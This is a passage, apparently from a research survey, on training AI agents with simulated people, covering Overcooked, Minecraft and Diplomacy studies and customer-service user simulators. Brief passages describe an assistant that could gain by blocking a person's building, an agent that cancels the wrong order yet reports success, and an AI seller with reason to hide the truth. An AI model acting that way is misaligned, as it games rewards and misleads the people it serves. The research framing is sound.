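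Twins may also react as the psychological literature predicts rather than as people do. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. A simulated manager might therefore respond to a famous sales technique but not to an unfamiliar version of it.

Even these experiments mostly present one situation and record one response. The second player in the trust game does react to another person's move, and the interview twins' correlation with people in that role was only 0.13. The two-week retest measured only how well people repeated their own answers, and the twins kept working from the original interview. A twin built from last year's interview would still buy early even if the manager has since learned to wait for the quarter-end discounts.

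## Partners trained in simulation for Overcooked, Minecraft and Diplomacy

Reactions are easier to study in games than in a purchasing department. A game has the same rules and exact scoring in simulation as in reality, so when an agent does worse with people than in training, the difference comes from the other players. From 2019, before language models became the usual way to simulate people, researchers used games to find out which simulated partners prepare an agent for real partners. The answer depended largely on the players' incentives, particularly whether they wanted the same thing, opposite things or something in between.

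### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for every soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The game's five kitchens call for different kinds of teamwork. In one, the cooks have to move around a ring without colliding.

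One agent learned by self-play, another learned in a small population of agents that trained together, and a third trained with a model of human players. To build this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action. They used half of the recordings for the training partner and the other half for a second model, which stood in for people during testing.

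The self-play agent did very well with a copy of itself but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did far better with the stand-in than the self-play agent did, despite never having played with that particular model before.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. Teams with the human-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its lead over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01) was statistically significant. But the researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the self-play agent was no longer significant (p = .06).

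The lead was also smaller with real people than with the behaviour-cloned model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt. A person who keeps bumping into an agent that doesn't give way learns to step aside, but the model never does. The simulation results therefore understated how well the self-play agent works with people, whereas the simulation errors that training exploits usually make an agent look better than it is.

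In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In the ring, it acted as if traffic went one way and kept colliding with the person until they gave way. The human-trained agent used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to follow the person's choice of route. It had no clear advantage in the two kitchens where the human model was poor.

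### Why chess programs escape the problem

Self-play worked for AlphaZero without any human partners because chess and Go have two players with exactly opposed interests. Game theorists call such games two-player zero-sum games. Let *u*(*π*, *σ*) be what the agent wins on average when it plays policy *π* and its opponent plays *σ*. The opponent wins −*u*(*π*, *σ*). The best result that the agent can guarantee is

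*v* = max over *π* of min over *σ* of *u*(*π*, *σ*).

If *π*\* is the policy that achieves this maximum, then *u*(*π*\*, *σ*) ≥ *v* for every possible opponent. In a symmetric game, *v* is 0, so an agent that plays *π*\* won't lose on average to anyone, however strangely they play. Self-play is a good way to look for *π*\*, because a copy of the agent trained to win will exploit every weakness it can find. An opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a move worth at least 3 and gets 7 because the opponent replies badly.

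When players share a goal, the same mistake hurts both of them. In the matching example, the agent chooses a move that is worth 8 if its partner plays the best reply, but the partner plays a different reply and they both get 1.

Coordination can also fail when the partner makes no mistakes. Suppose two cooks in the ring score 1 if they circle in the same direction and 0 if they collide. Both directions are equally good, so self-play will settle on one by chance. An agent that settled on clockwise scores 1 with its copy, but only 0.5 on average with people who are equally likely to go either way. More self-play can't improve this, because the agent already has the highest possible score in training. If a task involves three such arbitrary choices and all of them have to match, the chance of success with a stranger is one in eight.

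Part of the selling agent's work resembles a zero-sum game, because once both sides are certain to sign, every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer. But the buyer can walk away, so both sides also share an interest in reaching a deal, and the guarantee no longer applies. Two copies of the agent might learn to treat an opening offer of double the usual price as an invitation to split the difference, while a human buyer would probably stop answering.

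### Varied partners instead of human data

If the problem with self-play is that the agent meets only one way of doing things, training with many kinds of partner might solve it without human recordings. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Fictitious Co-Play, a method that applies domain randomisation to partners.

The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each: one from before training, one that scored half as well as the finished agent, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from beginners to experts. They then trained a new agent with these partners, which were no longer learning, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

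Each of the 33 training runs lasted a billion steps. At five steps a second, the speed of the later human study, the 33 runs together amount to about 209 years of play.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners and earned ten cents for every dish served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any of three other agents: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population, and one trained with a model of human players (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, although only narrowly to the agent trained with the human model (p = .047). Some participants remarked that certain partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved. The agent trained with the human model again outperformed the self-play agent, replicating the main result of Carroll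 and colleagues with different participants.

The beginners in the collection turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of dishes delivered in simulation.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all 96 partners | Trained with the 32 finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

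An agent trained only with experts has never had to deal with a partner who stands still, as the people in the study often did. Adding more partners mattered less than including earlier, less skilled versions of them. When paired with the model of human players, the agent delivered 8.4 dishes after training with 4 self-play partners and their earlier versions, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

Training with varied partners therefore needed no human data in this game, and worked better than training with a model of human play. But the model that Strouse and colleagues used had learned from only about 50 minutes of recorded play, at the same five steps a second, spread over five kitchens. A better model might have closed the gap, and they suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

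The partners also varied only in convention and skill. Every training run rewarded them for delivering as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers players with other preferences, such as one who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes in a kitchen that has both. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the same pot anyway, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Strouse and colleagues had warned of such failures if the reward didn't match how people approach a task. So if every simulated purchasing manager wants the lowest price, adding more of them with different habits and levels of experience won't prepare the selling agent for one who mostly wants to avoid blame.

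Later researchers looked for better kinds of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, also from 2023, reports a study with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Of the four agents, only the one trained on deliberately different conventions beat 3.25, the average score of people paired with an expert human (p = .045). An analysis of the games suggested that people followed several conventions and that the agent had found more than one of them.

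### Adapting to whoever turns up

When Rohin Shah, one of the researchers in the 2019 study, discussed the result online, someone objected that an agent might not need to learn about humans at all. On this view, a powerful enough learner could start by considering every possible partner, giving more weight to those with simpler behaviour, and adapt to whoever it met while making only a small, finite number of mistakes.

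If the partner's behaviour isn't random, this works much like narrowing down 1,000 types of manager with yes-or-no answers. The agent predicts whatever the weighted majority of its candidates would do, so each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true partner started with a share *w* of the weight, the agent makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, it makes at most 9.

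But the number is small only if the list of candidates is short. If the agent considers every possible computer program, and describing the partner takes 1,000 bits, *w* is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the limit is 1,000 mistakes. Shah doubted that the number would be small, and that AI systems would be powerful enough to learn in this way. He also argued that the more kinds of partner an agent has to be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. For example, two people who win if they both say "heads" or both say "tails" will probably match, but someone who has to match an arbitrary agent can only guess, because neither word is more likely.

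The objector also worried that an agent that merely adapts to its surroundings may never separate a person from the things around them, such as their phone or car, and would then judge poorly what the person values. A model trained on records of human behaviour, the objector argued, has to describe people in many situations, and its designers can find and use it. Shah largely agreed that AI systems would eventually just cope with whatever they encountered, but he expected that by then they would also have a good concept of a human, because humans are a natural category.

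Current work falls between these positions. *CooT* (2025), for example, trains a model to infer from a new partner's play so far how to coordinate with them, and tests it with people in three Overcooked kitchens. For the selling agent, the severity of each mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes, because nine collisions in a kitchen waste a few seconds, but the agent can't take back a letter to the manager's boss.

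### A builder whose plan the assistant can't see

In Overcooked, the agent knows the goal and only has to coordinate. An assistant usually has to find out what the person wants as well. Researchers describe this situation as an assistance game: a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. If *θ* stands for the person's goal, both players try to maximise the expected sum of

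*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*),

where *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ is the assistant's. The person sees *θ*, and the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person into a good rating, because the reward depends on the true goal. It also has a reason to find out what the goal is before it acts.

For years, researchers could solve these games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to house building in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

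A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of its possible moves and chooses the most promising one, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

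The assistant needed a simulated person to train with, so the researchers compared several. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, who worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The table compares three kinds of simulated builder with the real ones when both worked alone.

| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
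|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to finish the house | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained only to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The builder that only pursued the goal was much more efficient than a person. The pure imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind. A third builder combined the two approaches, imitating people but preferring actions that brought the house closer to completion. It predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitator did and worked at close to their speed. Assistants trained with this combined kind of builder also did best with other simulated builders, and assistants trained with purely goal-driven builders did worst.

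Eighteen sessions is very little data, but it was enough partly because the researchers had supplied each builder's blueprint and so knew what the builder wanted. Knowing the goal avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the builders' behaviour then reveals how they plan. The assistant could use what it learned about their planning to infer the goals of new builders. Nobody can give the selling agent a purchasing manager's goals in the same way.

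Working with the simulated builder from its training, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. In the test with people, 16 new participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which.

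Participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks.

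This is good evidence of transfer, since neither the participants nor their houses had appeared in training. But the study is small and didn't compare assistants trained with different simulated builders, so only simulation results support the claim that human-like builders make better training partners. An assistance game also assumes that both players want the same result, so the builders had every reason to make their wishes plain, unlike a manager bargaining with the assistant's owner.

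### Allies and rivals in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone moves at the same time. An army usually needs another army's support to take a defended place, so two players often do better by working together against a third, until one betrays the other. In the version most researchers have studied, players can't send messages to negotiate, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

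In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. DORA averaged a score of 78% in 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck, as theory would suggest for a zero-sum game. A program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time, but no human opponent had that much practice against it.

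In seven-player games, DORA's strength depended on which agents it played against. The next table shows results for one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and plays in a human-like way. Equal players would each score 14.3%.

| One copy of | With six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
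| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2–7.5%, depending on which run is alone |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was almost unbeatable among its copies but slightly below average among human-like players. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for allies to match their orders. If two allies attack together, one has to order the attack and the other has to order support for exactly that attack. Either ally can take either role, but an agent that expects the opposite arrangement wastes its move. Each training run had settled on its own habits for coordinating such moves.

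The agent that did so well with SearchBot started from a network trained on human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 such games for *No Press Diplomacy*. But self-play can still pull an agent away from human habits. Throughout training, the best version relied on move suggestions from a network trained on human games, and the researchers stopped its training early.

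A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, made closeness to human play part of what the agent maximises. Let *τ* be a policy that imitates human players, and let *D*(*π*, *τ*) measure how far the agent's policy *π* is from it. When the agent plans a move, it maximises

expected score − *λ*·*D*(*π*, *τ*),

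where *λ* sets the price of behaving unlike a human. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of a move *a*, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*)·exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

Suppose people choose one of two moves 90% of the time, and the rarer one is better by 0.1. The agent plays the better move 11% of the time with *λ* = 1, 23% of the time with *λ* = 0.1, and almost always with *λ* = 0.01. But if people never make a move, *τ*(*a*) is zero and the agent never makes it either, however good it looks. A selling agent trained this way would be very reluctant to write to a manager's boss if no supplier in its records had done so, even if the simulation wrongly predicted that the letter would work.

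Human players differ in how closely they follow the usual habits, so the method draws *λ* from a range of values when it predicts what others will do. The agent expects other players to play like people, but its own low *λ* leaves it freer than they are to choose the best reply. Self-play under these rules produces both a model of human players and an agent that does well with them. Laidlaw and colleagues used an earlier form of this technique for their simulated builders.

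The agent, named Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six humans, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents. Staying close to human play had made self-play help rather than hurt the agent's performance with real people, in a game that gave them reason to deceive.

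Researchers have since combined language models with strategic planning for the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in words. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose the moves. Human data is even more important when agents have to negotiate in words because, as Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a language that agents invented through self-play would almost certainly not be English.

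The tournament always put a single bot among humans, so the humans decided which habits were normal. The earlier results suggest that it matters who is in the majority, because SearchBot's human-like play achieved almost nothing when the other six players were copies of DORA. If most suppliers and purchasing departments one day negotiate through agents that trained with one another, a manager who bargains the way people usually do could find that those habits don't fit the agents' conventions.

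## How simulated customers differ from real ones

A simulated player in a game only has to choose among a few moves, but a simulated customer also has to decide what to mention, how to put it and when to lose patience, so it can differ from a real customer in many more ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these differences by having 451 people replace the simulated customer in a widely used test of AI agents.

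The test, τ-bench, covers customer service for an airline and an online shop. In each task, the customer gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. The agent sees the customer's messages but not these instructions. It can look up and change records in the company's database, and it must follow the company's policies. At the end, a program gives the agent a reward of 1 if the database is in the one state that the test's designers consider correct, and 0 otherwise.

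A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited three groups of people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. They then had 31 language models play the customer in those tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so consistent differences between the conversations came from the customers.

### An index of resemblance

The researchers counted features of the customers' messages and sorted them into four groups: communication style, information pattern, clarification and reaction to errors. For each feature, they compared the simulator's average, *M*, with the people's average, *H*, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

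100 × 2·min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*).

For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, and people did so in 15.3% of theirs. The score for this feature is 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7. Each group's score is the average of its features' scores.

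The coefficient depends on the ratio between the two averages, so the same absolute difference lowers the score more when the behaviour is rare. In one comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gave a score of 0. In the same comparison, people expressed uncertainty in 6% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in 7%. This difference is slightly larger, but the score was 92.

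Two more measures complete the index. One sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compares how often the agent succeeds at each level with simulated customers (*p*) and with people (*q*). If *n* is the number of tasks at a level and *N* the total, the calibration error is

Σ (*n*/*N*)·|*p* − *q*|.

The other error is the average difference between the ratings that people and language models gave the same conversations, as a fraction of each rating scale. Zhou and colleagues subtract each error from 1, multiply by 100, and average the two results with the four behavioural scores to get the User-Sim Index.

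| Part of the index | What it compares | Best of the 31 simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 60.8 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How much detail customers give, and how early | 88.9 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubts and objections | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 88.1 | 93.5 |
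| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Opinions of the agent afterwards | 78.3 | 97.4 |

The last column shows how well the three groups of people agreed with one another, which is about as high as a perfect simulator could expect to score. Their index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 = 76.0.

Each of the best scores in the table belongs to a different model, and even a simulator that combined all six would score only 81.9.

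A simulator can also get the outcomes right while behaving unlike people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as the groups of people matched one another, but its index was only 60.3. The behavioural scores compare averages, so a simulator that was polite in exactly 15.3% of every customer's messages would get a perfect politeness score, even if real customers ranged from never polite to always polite. The index can't detect the loss of individual variation found in simulations of particular people.

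### Customers who make the agent's job easy

The person returning the air purifier typed only a name and a postcode when the agent asked for identification, and later wrote that they weren't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

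People were also blunter when something went wrong. After the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, one participant kept repeating that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its plan or made an alternative request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. This measure is rough because a program searched all messages for certain phrases without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

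The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The work was much easier with simulated customers who volunteered everything and forgave mistakes.

Developers had fine-tuned four of the 31 models (MIMESIS was not among them) to act like users or to sound more human. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people. The four models didn't behave more realistically, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. HumanLM, another of the four, had the lowest index of all, 46.9.

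More capable models were not reliably more realistic either, so developers can't count on the next model to behave like real customers. Scores tended to rise with general ability among OpenAI's models but not in the other families. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Simulated customers give information more readily than real ones, which is the most damaging of these differences for an agent that has to learn people's incentives. Suppose a real purchasing manager answers an offer with "Too expensive." A simulated manager might add that finance has cut her budget by a tenth and that she needs the parts by May. An agent that learned from simulated managers like this one would rarely have to ask about budgets or deadlines, so it would get little practice at finding them out.

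### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Reinforcement learning needs a reward as well as a simulated customer, and Zhou and colleagues found problems with two common sources of reward. The first is ratings from a language model. GPT-5.1 rated conversations that the human participants had also rated, and it was much more generous than they were about how the agent came across. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher on average, or 55% of the range. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the range. Training on such ratings would do little to make an agent more pleasant to deal with, because its scores would already be high. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

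The second source is the program that checks the database. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successful. They also judged 33% of the conversations it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program accepts only one final state of the database, even if another would satisfy the customer. Other researchers have also found errors in some of the tasks.

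People's judgements can be wrong, though. Participants saw the conversation and some traces of the agent's work, but they could easily have missed a mistake in the database. An agent that cancels the wrong order and reports success may well get a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet discovered the error. Customers' ratings and the program's scores measure different things. The 63.6% and 77.8% are both the program's scores, so comparing them is fair, but neither is the share of customers who got what they wanted.

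### Asking for a more difficult customer

If simulated customers are too easy, developers could instruct them to be more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Feature | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
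| Messages with polite expressions | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it also became far too uncertain, and it showed less emotion even though the instructions asked for frustration. Most of the fall in the index came from the score for reaction to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. That score is low partly because the coefficient heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviour. A fall in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% is enough to lower that feature's score from 100 to 70. Calibration error doesn't have this weakness, and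 its rise also suggests that the new customers were less realistic. The trial shows that better instructions are hard to write, but it covered only one model and 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that writing them is impossible.

*RealUserSim* (2026) reports that language models exaggerate hand-written instructions about behaviour, by amounts that vary greatly from model to model. It instead guides its simulated users with 7,275 behavioural profiles extracted from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and language models.

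### What the participants had at stake

Zhou and colleagues paid the people in this study to act as customers with scripted goals, and nobody lost money if the agent refused a refund. Their impatience with a slow or confused agent was probably real, because the agent was taking up their time. But someone who is really owed $400 might argue for longer, exaggerate a fault or threaten to complain in public. The study can't show whether simulated customers would do these things as often as real ones.

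It also doesn't test whether a simulator knows what people want, because the researchers gave the people and the models the same goals. This was necessary for a fair comparison of behaviour, but a simulated purchasing manager would also need the right motives.

The gap between simulated and real customers may be wider than the index indicates. To remove careless work, Zhou and colleagues had a language model keep only the conversations in which the participant had followed the role with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If some of the rejected participants were merely curt or uncooperative, the screening made the human customers look more like the simulated ones.

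### Customers whom the simulation represents badly

All of these participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They used 18 of the online shop's tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the usual simulated customer, and recruited nine groups of people. Three groups were White speakers of Standard American English of different ages, and three were Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

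| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

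The calibration error here is in percentage points. The agent succeeded with 50.0% of simulated customers, almost exactly the right rate for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. A developer who tested the agent only in simulation would not learn that it worked less well for some customers. The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

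The cause of the gap is unclear. The two American groups wrote messages of similar length and were about equally polite, so these commonly measured features don't explain it. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2% for the other group), which suggests that it misunderstood them. But the study selected participants by both race and dialect, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

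Even for the first group, the near-perfect average hides errors that cancel out. For American participants as a whole, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the hardest tasks, which Seshadri and colleagues defined as those it failed in all five runs with simulated customers, but in only 39.0% of tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated customers were perfect, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. This selection effect doesn't affect the comparison between groups, because they all drew on the same tasks.

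Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. In most of the failures with people, the customer had been ambiguous, misunderstood something or done only part of the task. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might never teach the agent to handle these customer mistakes.

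Changes to the simulator's instructions again had mixed results. Telling it to be less polite improved calibration for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but made it worse for the other groups. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent change for Kenyan participants increased theirs by 8.6. The model playing the customer also affected the same agent's success rate, which was 67.0% over all 115 of the shop's tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

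### When the two sides want different things

Unlike a customer service agent, a seller or an employer often has something to gain from the other person's failure. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real people in such situations.

In two of the five scenarios, an AI hiring manager and a job candidate negotiate over salary and a start date. Each side has its own point values for the possible terms, which the other can't see. In one scenario, their interests are exactly opposed. In the other, a trade can help both, because moving the start from June to August gains the manager 2,400 points and loses the candidate only 800. If they agreed on $110,000 and 1 June, the manager would get 3,000 points and the candidate 3,800. With $115,000 and 1 August, the manager would get 3,900 and the candidate 4,500. To find this better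 deal, each has to work out what the other cares about.

In the other three scenarios, the AI has a reason to hide the truth. It might be selling laptops and know that a cheaper one would suit the customer.

The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with GPT-4o on both sides, then had 290 people take the human side, each in one scenario. They varied the AI's behaviour, including its warmth and whether it showed its reasoning to the other side. They also gave the simulated people high or low levels of extraversion and agreeableness, and measured both traits in the real participants with a questionnaire.

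| Effect | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion on points, opposed interests | Higher | Higher |
| Agreeableness on points, opposed interests | Lower | Little effect |
| Visible reasoning on points, opposed interests | Little effect | Lower |
| Visible reasoning on points, when both can gain | Little effect | Higher |
| Visible reasoning on truthfulness in the laptop sale, as a language model rated it | Lower | Higher |

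The clearest agreement between the simulations and the experiments with people was that extraverted candidates did better. In one of the truthfulness scenarios, visible reasoning also helped the AI achieve its goal in both. But in the hiring negotiations, the simulated person's personality mattered most, whereas real people responded mainly to the AI's behaviour, especially its visible reasoning. In both versions, people who could see the reasoning considered the manager less truthful and felt less successful themselves. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visible reasoning drew attention to the conflict between the two sides' goals. In the laptop sale, a language model rated the AI as more truthful when its reasoning was visible, but customers rated it as less truthful.

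These results are tentative. The method estimates the strength of each effect without testing its statistical significance, and each scenario had about 58 people spread over five versions of the AI. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of that trait. The simulated people also had explicit instructions to behave like introverts or extraverts, which probably made their personalities more influential than those of real people. Here too, the researchers supplied the human side's goals.

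*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) offers a possible reason for such disagreements. Changing one thing in a simulated experiment can also change what kind of person the model simulates, whereas real participants stay the same people. For example, if a simulated manager receives a letter addressed to her boss, the model may infer that suppliers have to go around her, and so simulate a more stubborn manager from the start. The experiment would then mix the effect of the letter with the effect of a different manager, and could make the letter seem more or less harmful than it is.

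### When one model writes both sides

Some simulations have a simpler flaw. A single model writes the whole conversation with access to everyone's goals, as in the method of Pang and colleagues. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how this access affects the result.

One study simulated the same social situations in three ways, using the language models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In the first, one model saw both characters' goals and wrote the entire conversation. In the second, two copies of the model each played one character and knew only that character's goal. In the third, the two copies could also see each other's private information. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters had achieved their goals. Conversations written by one model scored significantly higher than those between two copies that knew only their own character's goal.

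In one kind of situation, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, and each has a list of their own friends. The single writer could see both lists, so the right name came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% when each character could see only their own list. Characters who could see each other's lists did about as well as the single writer, so seeing both lists explains most of the difference.

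In the other scenario, two people bargain over second-hand goods. When a single writer (one model controlling both people) produced the conversation, they reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate characters. Characters who could see each other's goals still did significantly worse than the single writer, so knowledge of those goals doesn't fully explain the difference. A model that controls both people tends to make them agree, whereas separate characters often walked away if a deal looked unlikely.

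An agent can learn both habits from such conversations. Zhou, Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conversations by a single writer, then had it play characters with private goals. It reached deals 93% of the time, up from 30%, but barely improved at finding the common friend. It had learned to suggest names early and confidently, as the writer did, but it didn't have the second list. The selling agent could pick up the same habit. If a manager's highest price is equally likely to be any of five amounts, a writer who knows the price can have the seller name it in the first email every time. An agent that copies this opening without knowing the price will be right one time in five.

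No people took part in these conversations, so the 30% doesn't measure how often real people would reach a deal. Newer models may well bargain better, but any writer that can see both sides' goals can take the same shortcut. Human judges found the single writer's conversations more natural than those between characters who had to work out what the other wanted, so people may not notice the shortcut by reading the results.

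## Assistants trained on simulated users and tested on real ones

Some differences between simulated and real customers may not matter for training. A selling agent probably loses nothing by practising on simulated customers who write "Thank you very much" when real ones write "thx". Suh and colleagues therefore propose judging a simulator by the assistant it produces. They trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people try them.

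### The training loop

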